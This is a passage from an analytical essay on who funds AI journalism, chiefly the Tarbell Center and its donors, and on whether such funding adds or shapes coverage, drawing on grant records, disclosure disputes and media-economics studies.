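Some foundations are more concerned with the harm AI does now than with future catastrophes. The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network belong to Humanity AI, a coalition that pledged $500 million over five years in October 2025. That averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient gave in 2025. In September 2026 the coalition offered $10 million to American nonprofits for community-led projects on education, work, and the arts and humanities (Humanity AI, 2026). The call isn't aimed at newsrooms, though a play about AI at work might qualify. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that pays for reporting, supports journalists who investigate how governments and companies use algorithms.

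The AI companies also give newsrooms money, mostly to help them use AI. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft put up $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for their own products, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). The Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, runs the programme. Five local news organisations each received $500,000 to hire an AI specialist on a two-year fellowship. The institute says the goal is to help local publishers build sustainable businesses with AI, and its chief executive said in OpenAI's announcement that the fellowships were meant to promote the use of AI.

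Later recipients include the nonprofit investigative newsroom ProPublica, which planned to hire an engineer to see how machine learning could help reporters who gather evidence from the public. Lenfest also gave the *San Francisco Standard* $150,000 for projects that include an AI-powered news app, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*. OpenAI has separately supported the American Journalism Project, which funds local news.

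These grants don't pay anyone to report on AI risk, so they fall outside the definition of funded work, although the engineer at ProPublica may well help reporters uncover something important, even about AI. The grants do help explain how a newsroom could take money from an AI company and from that company's critics in the same year.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
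| Coefficient Giving | Training for Good | $999,000 | September 2023 | Tarbell Fellowship and running costs |
| Coefficient Giving | Tarbell Center | $23.1 million in five grants (may include the row above) | By autumn 2026 | Support for the center |
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | Tarbell Center | $807,000 | September 2026 | General support |
| Tarbell Center | *Machine Gods* | $480,000 | October 2026 | Free video podcast, twice a week |
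| Tarbell Center | NPR's Power and Influence team | $250,000 | October 2026 | Coverage of AI, politics and money |
| Humanity AI | American nonprofits | $10 million on offer | September 2026 | Community-led projects |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Local newsrooms, through Lenfest | $5 million in cash, $5 million in credits | October 2024 | Using AI in the news business |
| Lenfest Institute | *San Francisco Standard* | $150,000 | February 2026 | AI news products |

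### How funders choose

Coefficient relies on its own staff. Of the 119 who work on grants, 43 are on teams that focus on AI, and they usually look for projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. Coefficient also has a standing call for projects that build the field, which can include media. Its public lists for 2025 contain 232 grants, averaging $1.8 million. Staff with that much money and time can study an organisation closely and support it for years. But if they misjudge the value of AI journalism, no other funder is large enough to make up for the mistake.

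Staff can also choose a subject and invite proposals. In Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, two funders offer about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the first application should take less than an hour. A call like this can create policy research that nobody had planned, but the funders choose the question before any researcher applies.

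*Regranting* gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400. One regrantor, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended $10,000 for Tarbell. Another, Marcus Abramovitch, gave Tarbell $7,500 after talking to its executive director, Cillian Crosson, for about an hour and a half.

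Small, quick grants can matter a lot to a new organisation. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four people in August 2023 and later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million. But the example comes from a fundraising appeal, which naturally features successes, and Timaeus might have found the $143,000 somewhere else.

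SFF asks several part-time evaluators to rate each applicant. Twelve took part in 2026. Each evaluator draws a *marginal value curve* for each project, showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the project has already received. The curve usually slopes downwards because organisations spend their first money on what they need most. Software then has the evaluators take turns giving out small amounts, each of which goes to the project that evaluator values most at that point.

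In a simplified example, Ana and Ben each have $300,000 to divide between a newsroom and a treaty project, in blocks of $100,000. They rate the successive blocks like this:

| | 1st $100,000 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: newsroom | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana: treaty project | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben: newsroom | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: treaty project | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If Ana and Ben ignored each other, Ana would give $100,000 to the newsroom and $200,000 to the treaty project, and Ben would give all $300,000 to the treaty project. The treaty project would receive $500,000, although neither evaluator sees much use in even a fourth block.

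Now suppose they take turns. Ana gives her first block to the newsroom, which she rates at 10, and Ben gives his to the treaty project. Ana then gives the treaty project a second block, because she rates that at 7 and a second block for the newsroom at 6. Ben gives the treaty project a third. Ana rates a fourth block for the treaty project at only 1, so she gives her last block to the newsroom. Ben gives his last $100,000 to the treaty project. The newsroom gets $200,000 and the treaty project $400,000.

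Ana's last decision accounts for additionality, because she moves her money after Ben has paid for something she would otherwise have funded. An evaluator who expects a newspaper to hire a reporter anyway can likewise give a grant for that job a value near zero. The result still depends on the quality of the ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has been an SFF recommender three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he says that he didn't have time to investigate every promising applicant seriously and relied on rules of thumb, although he worked far more hours than SFF required.

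Final decisions can also depart from the ratings. The head of the company that runs SFF's process admitted in September 2026 that some projects with evaluators' support had not gone forward. The company also said it didn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". That standard shouldn't rule out a careful investigation, but it might rule out a film meant to frighten people.

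### Would the work have happened anyway?

Grant records can't show whether the money adds anything, but a few named cases offer clues. Tarbell used to fund the work of Kai Williams, a reporter at the newsletter Understanding AI. In *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, the newsletter's founder told paying subscribers that their money would now cover Williams's salary.

Perhaps the newsletter couldn't afford a reporter at first, and Williams's work helped attract the subscribers who now pay him. In that case, Tarbell's temporary funding created a lasting job. Or perhaps the newsletter could have hired him from the start, and the grant mostly saved its founder money. Subscription figures from before and after Williams arrived would help settle this, as would knowing whether the founder had already been trying to hire someone. The case suggests that readers will pay for some AI journalism.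 But Understanding AI explains the technology to people who want to follow it, and economic theory predicts that such work will find buyers, so its success is weak evidence that anyone would pay for a six-month investigation.

The $480,000 grant to *Machine Gods* looks harder to defend. Roose and Newton previously hosted *Hard Fork*, a popular technology podcast, so they had an audience and probably other potential backers. Suppose there was a 95 percent chance that they would have made the new show without Tarbell. The grant then raised the chance by five percentage points, which works out to $9.6 million per additional show. The same money would pay four to six Tarbell fellows for a year, and it exceeds all of Tarbell's reporting grants over the previous four years combined.

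Tarbell might reply that the money can improve a show that would exist anyway. *Machine Gods* is free, and a grant could replace the income a paywall would have brought in. It could also pay for reporting that two presenters wouldn't have time to do. If the grant covers one year of two episodes a week, it comes to about $4,600 an episode, enough for some real research. A well-known presenter can also bring a neglected subject to people who would never read a specialist newsletter. Whether the grant adds any of this depends on what the hosts would have made without it, which only they and NPR can know.

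NPR's other grant, for $250,000, seems more likely to add coverage, because its stated purpose is to expand reporting on how AI intersects with politics, money and power, according to Editor & Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. But if NPR had already planned to spend $100,000 more on that subject, the grant may add only $150,000 of coverage. To check, a donor would need the budget NPR drew up before it heard about the grant.

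The smaller reporting grants vary in the same way. Roush (2026) notes in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* that they can pay for journalists' time. A freelancer who can't afford to spend two months on a story may drop it without the grant. A staff reporter already has a salary, so a grant for her time may add little, but a grant for travel or data could let her report a story that her editor had refused to pay for.

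In his 2025 review of Tarbell, Mowshowitz wrote that he wasn't sure AI journalism needed more investment, or that people who want to do it need fellowships. He sees more technology reporting every day and never runs short of material. Yet he also called Tarbell "pretty unique" and said he would be fine with giving it a good deal more money. His doubts deserve some weight because he reads AI news for a living and judges grants. But the growing number of articles doesn't show how many required months of work, and he was writing almost a year before Tarbell announced its $10 million programme.

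Hobbhahn's experience suggests that fellows could leave readers better informed even if they take the place of other reporters and add few articles. He says that several Tarbell journalists have interviewed him, and that they often write better articles than their senior colleagues. They had read his papers, he says, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than he was used to. He adds that by "better" he doesn't mean that they agreed with him.

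That is one man's impression, and he gave it while explaining why he was recommending a donation. The fellowships may also go to journalists who would have read the paper before calling anyway. An independent comparison of errors in stories by fellows and by their colleagues would be more convincing, especially if the checkers didn't know who had written each story.

Small donors have to consider what Coefficient would do without them. Suppose it wants Tarbell to have $5 million next year and will cover whatever others don't. If other donors give $50,000, Coefficient gives $4.95 million and Tarbell is no better off. The $50,000 in effect goes to whatever Coefficient funds next. Abramovitch disliked Tarbell's efforts to raise money from other donors and worried that it was growing fast without being very cost-effective, but donated anyway. But a newsroom that gets 89 percent of its money from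 one funder could collapse if that funder changed its mind, and having other donors makes that a little less likely.

How much a grant adds also depends on whether funders are short of money or of good projects. Mowshowitz says that he struggled to find worthy applicants for SFF in 2021, but that by 2025 there were more than it could support. SFF's recommendations then rose from about $34 million in 2025 to $63 million in 2026. As more money arrives, an applicant whom one funder turns down has a better chance with another, so each grant is likely to add less than it would have in a year with less funding.

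Funders could estimate how much their grants add by finding out what rejected applicants did without the money. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project that Manifund houses, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the applications, so at least 58 projects had a reviewer's support and got nothing. The more of those projects that went ahead at full size anyway, the less the 33 grants probably added. Tarbell will also narrowly reject some newsrooms after its December deadline, and it could ask them a year later what they did instead.

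## Disclosures and content studies: do donors shape what is said?

On October 15, 2025, NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas as part of the company's court battle with Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. According to the article, the nonprofits considered the subpoenas far too broad and thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

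The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the connection, and NBC added a disclosure to the published story without announcing it. Tani, who revealed the complaint that December, writes that OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting itself.

OpenAI wouldn't comment on the complaint. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the company was trying to discredit the story instead of addressing its findings. He also said Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest funder, said it plays no part in coverage decisions. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, is a former executive editor of *TIME*, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows.

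OpenAI was right about the disclosure. NBC should have mentioned the connection from the start, because the institute was one of the aggrieved parties in the story. But the connection is poor evidence that the institute influenced the story. Its recorded gift of $150,000 is about 0.6 percent of Tarbell's recorded funding to date, and was perhaps 2 percent of what Tarbell had received by then. Other reporters can also ask to see the subpoenas, and a powerful company subpoenaing seven of its critics is newsworthy regardless of who funds the reporter.

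Few people in this dispute are fully independent of it. Tani's own outlet, Semafor, had a Tarbell fellow for several weeks but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He asked a specialist in nonprofit media ethics for an opinion, but the specialist had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined.

### What readers learn from a disclosure

NBC's note covered one story. A Fox News report, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026), made the broader complaint that outlets including *TIME* and The Verge had not told readers that a nonprofit backed by an investor in the AI company Anthropic was funding their AI reporters.

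*TIME* has identified at least one fellow, Tharin Pillay, as Tarbell-supported on his author page, so the argument is partly about where to disclose the funding. Readers who find an article through a search engine will probably never open the author's page, so a line in the article itself is better, and it costs the outlet nothing.

Deciding how much a disclosure line should include is harder. "Tarbell supports this reporter" is accurate, but most readers won't know who funds Tarbell. A fuller version would name Coefficient, and could add that the couple behind it invested in Anthropic. That much detail would be excessive in a review of a photo-editing app. A sensible rule would be to name Tarbell every time, and to name a donor whenever the story concerns that donor, a company the donor has a stake in, or one of that company's main rivals.

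Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers whose pay depended on accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the guessers were told about this incentive. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

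Reporters have editors, and rivals who look for their mistakes, so the effect may well be smaller in a newsroom. Still, readers can learn from a disclosure that bias is possible, but not how large it is.

### What the fellows write about

The Washington Examiner reviewed the stories published by Tarbell's 2025 fellows for bias and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The fellows wrote about chatbots that might encourage self-harm, models that mislead users, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, and data centres' electricity use. The Examiner concluded that donors were paying for stories that amplified their own concerns.

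But the Examiner reported no comparison with other AI reporters. Many reporters without a fellowship also wrote about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, so we can't tell whether the fellows' choices were unusual. Several subjects on the list, such as deepfakes and electricity bills, also fit the accusation badly, because they aren't the main worries of donors who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. The Examiner also found a handful of positive stories, including one by the *South China Morning Post* fellow about a Chinese company whose researchers had become more efficient with AI.

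The same article cites The Argument, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, in June 2025 for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The outlet later published a piece in favour of letting people sue AI companies and a positive review of a book that accuses those companies of risking human extinction. The more likely explanation for this coverage is that the donor chose writers who already shared many of its opinions. A donor who wanted to buy alarm about AI would hardly have described the grant that way.

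In November 2026, *Follow The Money* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) accused Tarbell's beneficiaries of helping to drive critical coverage of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The article is partisan and draws on one researcher's social-media threads. By that researcher's count, Tarbell fellows at seven newsrooms produced 16 pieces on the story, or about two per newsroom. Freedom Bunker adds that the Tarbell-funded podcast *Machine Gods* covered it in five of its first 11 episodes. Again, there are no comparable figures for journalists or podcasts without Tarbell funding.

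Freedom Bunker acknowledges that the *New York Times* broke the story and that no grant record links money to a particular article or episode. Tarbell also announced its podcast grant a month before the first of those five episodes, when nobody had yet reported the story. The grant therefore could not have been payment for covering it, though Tarbell could have picked presenters who were likely to cover such a story in a certain way.

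### Four routes of influence

A donor can affect coverage by ordering a story, choosing whom to fund, making grantees afraid to offend, or paying for some subjects and not others. An editorial firewall is designed to stop donors from ordering stories, and does much less about the other three.

| Route | Invented example | What a firewall does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a story | A donor asks an editor to investigate a particular company | Blocks it, if editors enforce the rule |
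| Choosing whom to fund | A donor picks reporters who already fear AI | Leaves it open |
| Self-censorship | An editor drops a story that might upset a donor before a grant renewal | Reduces it at best |
| Setting the agenda | A donor pays for stories on AI accidents but not on AI in medicine | Leaves it open |

The strictest rules keep donors out of decisions about individual stories. ProPublica's *Gift Acceptance Practices* bars donors from dictating coverage or requiring approval before publication. Donors also get no advance notice of what the newsroom is reporting, so they can't press anyone to drop a story they don't know is coming. They can still decline to renew a grant after reading the published story.

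Choosing whom to fund can shift coverage even if the donor never speaks to an editor and every story is accurate. Suppose a newsroom publishes 500 technology stories a year, and 50 of them, or 10 percent, are about dangers from AI. A foundation pays for one more reporter, who writes 60 stories a year, 24 of them about such dangers. Stories about AI dangers then make up 74 of the newsroom's 560 technology stories, or about 13 percent.

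Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. This policy probably prevents crude ideological screening, but it can't control who applies. Whoever designs the fellows' training course also decides which experts and arguments they encounter first.

The pressure to self-censor depends on how much a journalist needs the donor. A fellow at Bloomberg who wants to stay in journalism has to impress Bloomberg's editors, and gains little by pleasing Coefficient. The staff of *Transformer*, Tarbell's own publication, depend more on Coefficient, which Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names as its primary funder. If a critical article raised the chance of losing a $20 million grant by one percentage point, it would cost $200,000 in expected funding. Transformer says it is editorially independent of its funders, and its editors may well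 ignore that expected loss. But a firewall can't ensure that they do, because editors can censor themselves without hearing from the donor.

It is normal for donors to fund coverage of particular subjects. AJI, the institute behind the Washington news site NOTUS, follows standards from the Institute for Nonprofit News that allow such donations as long as the newsroom controls the content. These grants can usefully fill a gap, for example if no one covers AI in state legislatures, but the donor has still chosen to prioritize legislatures over other subjects, such as hospitals.

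Donors with different opinions about AI set different agendas. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) announces up to $25,000 each for nine journalists on five continents to investigate data centres and other infrastructure, governments' use of AI models, and surveillance. The center says it wants reporting on AI's current effects at a time when large technology companies are pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". A reporter who wants to investigate whether AI could help someone build a bioweapon would probably have a better chance of funding from Tarbell.

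OpenAI is also a donor with an agenda. American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) announces a renewed partnership worth more than $5 million to help local newsrooms develop products with AI. Having donors with different agendas protects readers from any one donor's opinions, but imperfectly, because the sums are so unequal. The Pulitzer Center's nine fellows will share at most $225,000, less than half of what Tarbell gave to *Machine Gods*.

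### The same argument about congressional staff

In 2023, two years before the NBC dispute, Politico raised similar questions about people who help write laws. It reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had funded fellows working on AI in Democratic Senate offices. Politico described Horizon as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy, according to Tani. The Washington Examiner later described fellows at think tanks and government offices across the capital, some of whom worked on policies that mattered to Horizon's funders.

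Horizon has responded to such criticism by saying it is nonpartisan and denying that it places fellows to advance particular policies. Its defenders can also point out that Congress lacks technical expertise and that scientific societies have paid for fellows there since the 1970s. A senator can ignore a fellow's advice, just as an editor at Bloomberg can reject a Tarbell fellow's story.

But a news story appears in public under the reporter's name, so OpenAI could read the NBC article, find out who had paid its author and complain. A memo to a senator is usually private, so if it leaves out a good objection to a bill, the people who would have raised that objection may never find out. Disclosure therefore matters more for policy staff than for reporters, and a register of outside-funded staff, listing the bills they work on, would help.

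Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to launch a Georgetown University research centre and added $38.9 million in 2021, according to Freedom Bunker. Ben Buchanan, who had run a programme there, went on to work on AI in the Biden White House. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. If that account is right, taxpayers bore the cost, so this was a much weaker financial tie than a donor-funded salary. The grants may still have affected which experts were available to the White House.

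If Open Philanthropy chose people whose judgement it already trusted, it could expect many of them to reach conclusions it liked without being told what to write. Critics see this as influence, and supporters see it as a sensible way to find experts. Both can be right, and the disagreement is about whether other points of view have comparable access.

### Studies of foundations and advertisers

Scott, Bunce and Wright's *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), the best-known interview study of the question, draws on 74 interviews with people in nonprofit international news, including funders and journalists. The researchers found that foundation money changed journalists' work, although foundations did not try to dictate what they wrote. Journalists took on tasks other than reporting and produced longer pieces on subjects outside the day's news agenda but within the themes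 that foundations wanted to fund.

This is roughly what one would expect from the firewall rules, since donors kept away from individual stories but influenced the choice of subject. In AI journalism, for example, the Pulitzer Center is for the first time requiring each of its fellows to carry out an "impact plan" as well as an investigation, taking the findings to affected communities and policymakers. This may lead more people to use the reporting, but it also gives journalists a reason to look for findings that somebody can use.

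Interviews can miss donors' influence because funders and journalists both have reasons to deny interference, and people may not notice their own self-censorship. The 74 interviews also cannot measure how much coverage changed.

Researchers who study advertisers can measure more, because advertising spending varies by month and by company. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) examined the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. When government advertising in a newspaper was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary variation), the newspaper devoted 0.23 of a front page less to government corruption that month, or nearly three front pages less over a year.

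In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Reuter and Zitzewitz found that three personal-finance magazines were more likely to recommend the mutual funds of companies that had advertised with them, even after accounting for the funds' other characteristics. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* showed no such pattern. The harm to readers was small, because the funds the magazines would otherwise have recommended later earned similar returns.

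A third study, Beattie, Durante and colleagues' *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), looked at recalls of unsafe cars. American newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly, and the effect was stronger for more serious defects. Newspapers that had to compete for readers showed less bias.

None of these studies assigned advertising at random. A government may buy more space in newspapers that were already friendly, although the Argentine study did control for lasting differences between newspapers. The results also don't fully apply to donors. Carmakers want newspapers to leave out bad news about their cars, whereas donors mostly want them to add stories about a subject. A rival can expose an omission by publishing the missing story, but it can't do much about another newspaper running too many stories about AI.

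The contrast between the finance magazines and the big newspapers is probably the most useful result. The magazines depended far more on advertising by fund companies. If that dependence explains the contrast, a placement at Bloomberg is less worrying than a publication with one main funder, and researchers looking for donor influence should start with *Transformer*.

### A study that could settle the matter

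Researchers could test the Examiner's accusation with a randomized experiment. Suppose Tarbell chose 32 finalists it would be happy to fund and gave fellowships to 16 of them by lottery. Coders would read everything the 32 published over the following year, with names and outlets removed, and record each story's subject, tone, sources and factual errors. Because of the lottery, a clear difference between the two groups would probably be an effect of the fellowship.

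A second comparison would show the effect of selection. If the 16 finalists who lost the lottery wrote more about catastrophic risk than ordinary reporters covering AI at similar outlets, the fellowship would be attracting or choosing people already inclined to write about it. The Examiner's review does not separate this selection effect from the effect of the fellowship itself.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 10 percent of the lottery losers' stories were about catastrophic risk, against 15 percent of the fellows'. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 680 stories from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Sixteen fellows writing five stories a month for nine months would produce 720, or 45 each. But one reporter's stories tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number by different people. With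 a modest resemblance (a correlation of 0.05), researchers would need about 2,200 stories from each group, or three years of fellowships.

The results would be more convincing if the researchers also reported how many, if any, of the finalists who lost the lottery left journalism and published nothing, and if they counted the whole newsroom's stories. An editor with a fellow covering AI risk may move other reporters to other topics, so the newsroom's coverage of AI risk might hardly change even if the fellow writes only about extinction.

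Coders should also record how stories treat Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because the balance matters given what some of Tarbell's donors own. Tani says that fellows have criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he gives no numbers.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Dustin Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that his investment was expected to be worth billions when the company went public in November 2026. Shapira (2026), who recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round and is one of its largest shareholders. Shapira sees a "delicious irony" in using money made from building AI to pay for efforts to restrain it.

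The donors' financial interest is real, but work on AI risk could either help or hurt it. An exposé of OpenAI might send customers to Anthropic and make these donors' shares more valuable. A law that every large AI company must obey could also help Anthropic, if it found compliance easier than its rivals did. But a treaty that halted the development of more powerful AI would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money, and Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI training and a global off-switch. Moskovitz urged Anthropic and its rivals to slow down in the week of the share sale. Donors who cared only about their shares would be unlikely to support slowing or halting AI development.

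The donors' stakes should therefore worry us more when a story criticizes one of Anthropic's rivals, which could serve their financial interest, than when it calls for every company to slow down, which goes against it. Readers most need to know about the stake in critical stories about rivals. Even an honest donor might notice a competitor's faults sooner than those of a company whose founders are old friends.

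Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to the *New York Times* as cited by Freedom Bunker, so they can't spend the gains on themselves. But if the nonprofit holds $5 billion in shares, a 10 percent fall in the price leaves it with $500 million less to give away. Staff who believe their grants save lives might care more about that loss than about any personal gain.

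Coefficient went further in October 2026. Manifund reports that, by default, Coefficient and its partner foundation Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Coefficient wants to fund AI policy without a financial interest in the companies affected. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

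This breaks the link fairly well, because a malaria charity doesn't choose AI reporters or draft AI laws. Coefficient still has some interest, since it also supports the charity and would like it to have more money. The policy is also about companies that Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in, and the Anthropic investment was made years earlier. Unless the donors apply the same rule to the Anthropic shares, the policy will do little about the stake that critics criticize most.

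The Astralis Foundation, which pools donors' money for AI safety work, tries to prevent donor influence through the way it raises money. It accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, and it says it has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Few organisations could easily do the same. Tarbell, for example, would have to replace Coefficient, its dominant funder.

The Tarbell Center says it refuses anonymous donations above $10,000. That limit is about 0.04 percent of its recorded funding, so an anonymous donor could not gain much influence with a single gift. The rule requires large donors to be named but does not limit how much they can give.

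The Tarbell Center has shown that it will turn down some money. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It also stopped accepting funds through the site. But the amount was only about 0.1 percent of Tarbell's recorded funding, and returning a large Coefficient grant on principle would be much harder.

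The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule against work that inflames public debate applies directly to speech. The company that runs its grant process also doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", according to Manifund. He kept an earlier, smaller grant that the fund had already paid.

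Donors are entitled to refuse to pay for calls to violence, but the standard about inflaming debate is much vaguer, and a truthful investigation could fail it. If reporters proved that a company had hidden a dangerous accident, many readers would be furious, as a cautious evaluator could have predicted. Applicants who saw the fund withdraw a grant over public statements may now be more careful about what they publish, including criticism of AI companies or the fund's own donors.

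## Natural and randomised experiments on journalism

Whether donors distort coverage matters much less if coverage has no effect. That effect is hard to measure because reporters and officials respond to the same events. When a factory explodes, newspapers write about it and the government tightens the rules, but the government might have done so without the coverage. The worst explosions also get the most articles and the strictest rules, so researchers who simply compared coverage with regulation would attribute the explosion's effect to the press. They need something that changes the amount of coverage but is unrelated to the event's severity. They have found a few examples, all outside AI.

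### Two storms in India

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American television news covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of almost the same size. Two days after that earlier storm, the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which entitled its victims to American aid, while the victims of the 1999 storm got none.

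*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US networks' evening news covered about one in ten of them, and the US government's disaster office gave relief to about one in five.

Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. Much of that gap existed because worse disasters attract both coverage and aid. It shrank to between 13 and 16 points once the researchers accounted for the numbers of people killed and affected. But they couldn't measure everything that makes a disaster serious, such as how badly survivors were coping, so even the smaller gap could exaggerate the effect of coverage.

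To get around this, they used the fixed length of a news broadcast. A half-hour programme that spends longer on one story has less time for the others. The researchers recorded whether the Olympics were on and how many minutes the networks gave to their top three items each day, which came to sixteen and a half on the day of O. J. Simpson's acquittal. The Olympics don't make an earthquake in Peru any less deadly. In the data, disasters at busy times for news were neither more nor less severe than others, allowing for the season, year, country and type of disaster. If victims were still less likely to get aid at those times, the severity of the disaster couldn't be the reason.

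"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) found that natural disasters were less likely to get US government relief when other stories took up more of the television news. When the top three items took up an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

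Out of every 100 disasters, the busier news kept four off television and three from receiving aid. If busy news affects aid only by reducing coverage, about three-quarters of the disasters that lost coverage lost their aid as a result. The researchers' fuller calculation gives 68 percent for borderline disasters, which get on television only when little else is happening. For the average disaster, Eisensee and Strömberg put the effect at no more than about 16 percentage points, because the government will help after a huge earthquake and ignore many small floods whatever the networks show.

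The margin of error around the 68 percent estimate runs from about 19 percent to more than 100, and using the Olympics alone gives an estimate of 110 percent, which is impossible for a probability. The study is good evidence that coverage matters, but its estimates are too imprecise to show reliably how much.

The study's main weakness is its assumption that busy news affects aid only through coverage. The Olympics might also distract officials from their work. When the researchers excluded four Summer Games that had caused political trouble, the link between the Olympics and aid was just as strong. They also excluded the third of disasters that occurred at the busiest times each year, and the estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, though it became less precise. They couldn't determine why coverage mattered. Viewers may have lobbied for aid, or officials may have wanted good publicity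 or taken the broadcast as a sign that the public cared.

### Congressional districts that newspapers neglect

In a study with the political scientist James Snyder, Strömberg used a different accident, which is that congressional districts are drawn without regard to where newspapers sell. In one Missouri district, 93 percent of the *St. Joseph News-Press*'s readers lived inside the boundary, so its editors had a strong reason to cover the local member of Congress. People in the south of the same district read the *Kansas City Star*, which had only 18 percent of its readers in the district.

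In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg (2008) measured how closely newspapers' readerships match districts, and called this measure *congruence*. For each newspaper sold in a county, they multiplied its share of the county's newspaper sales by the share of its readers who live in the district, then added the results. If one newspaper has 60 percent of the county's sales and 90 percent of its readers live in the district, and another has 40 percent of sales and 20 percent of its readers live there, congruence is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62.

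"Press Coverage and Political Accountability" (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) combined article counts from 161 newspapers between 1991 and 2002 with voter surveys and congressional records. It compared congressional districts by "congruence", which is higher when more of the readers of the newspapers sold in a district live there. Moving from no congruence to perfect congruence added about 50 articles a year about the representative and made voters nearly 30 percentage points more likely to be able to name a candidate. Representatives testified at congressional hearings 46 percent more often, usually to argue for money for their districts, and federal spending in the area was 10 percent higher.

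Few real districts differ that much. The standard deviation of congruence between districts is 0.24, so a typical difference means about a quarter of those effects, or roughly 11 percent more appearances and 2.4 percent more spending. (The working paper's conclusion says slightly less than half, but it uses 0.45, which is the average, as the standard deviation.)

People in high-congruence areas were no better at naming their senators, whose coverage doesn't depend on district boundaries, which suggests that they don't simply follow politics more closely. The researchers also looked at counties that redistricting moved to a different district, which changed the coverage but not the place, and found that voters' knowledge changed as expected. The effect on spending fell to between 3 and 5 percent and was only weakly significant, possibly because Congress had committed much of the money years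 earlier.

The spending result is therefore the least reliable, and also the closest to a governance outcome. More federal money for one district is also not necessarily good policy, because taxpayers elsewhere have to pay for it. *Television Market Size and Political Accountability in the US House of Representatives* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2022) applied a similar method to television. In smaller markets, stations covered representatives more and voters knew more about them, but the effects on what representatives did were more limited.

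### When a newspaper closes

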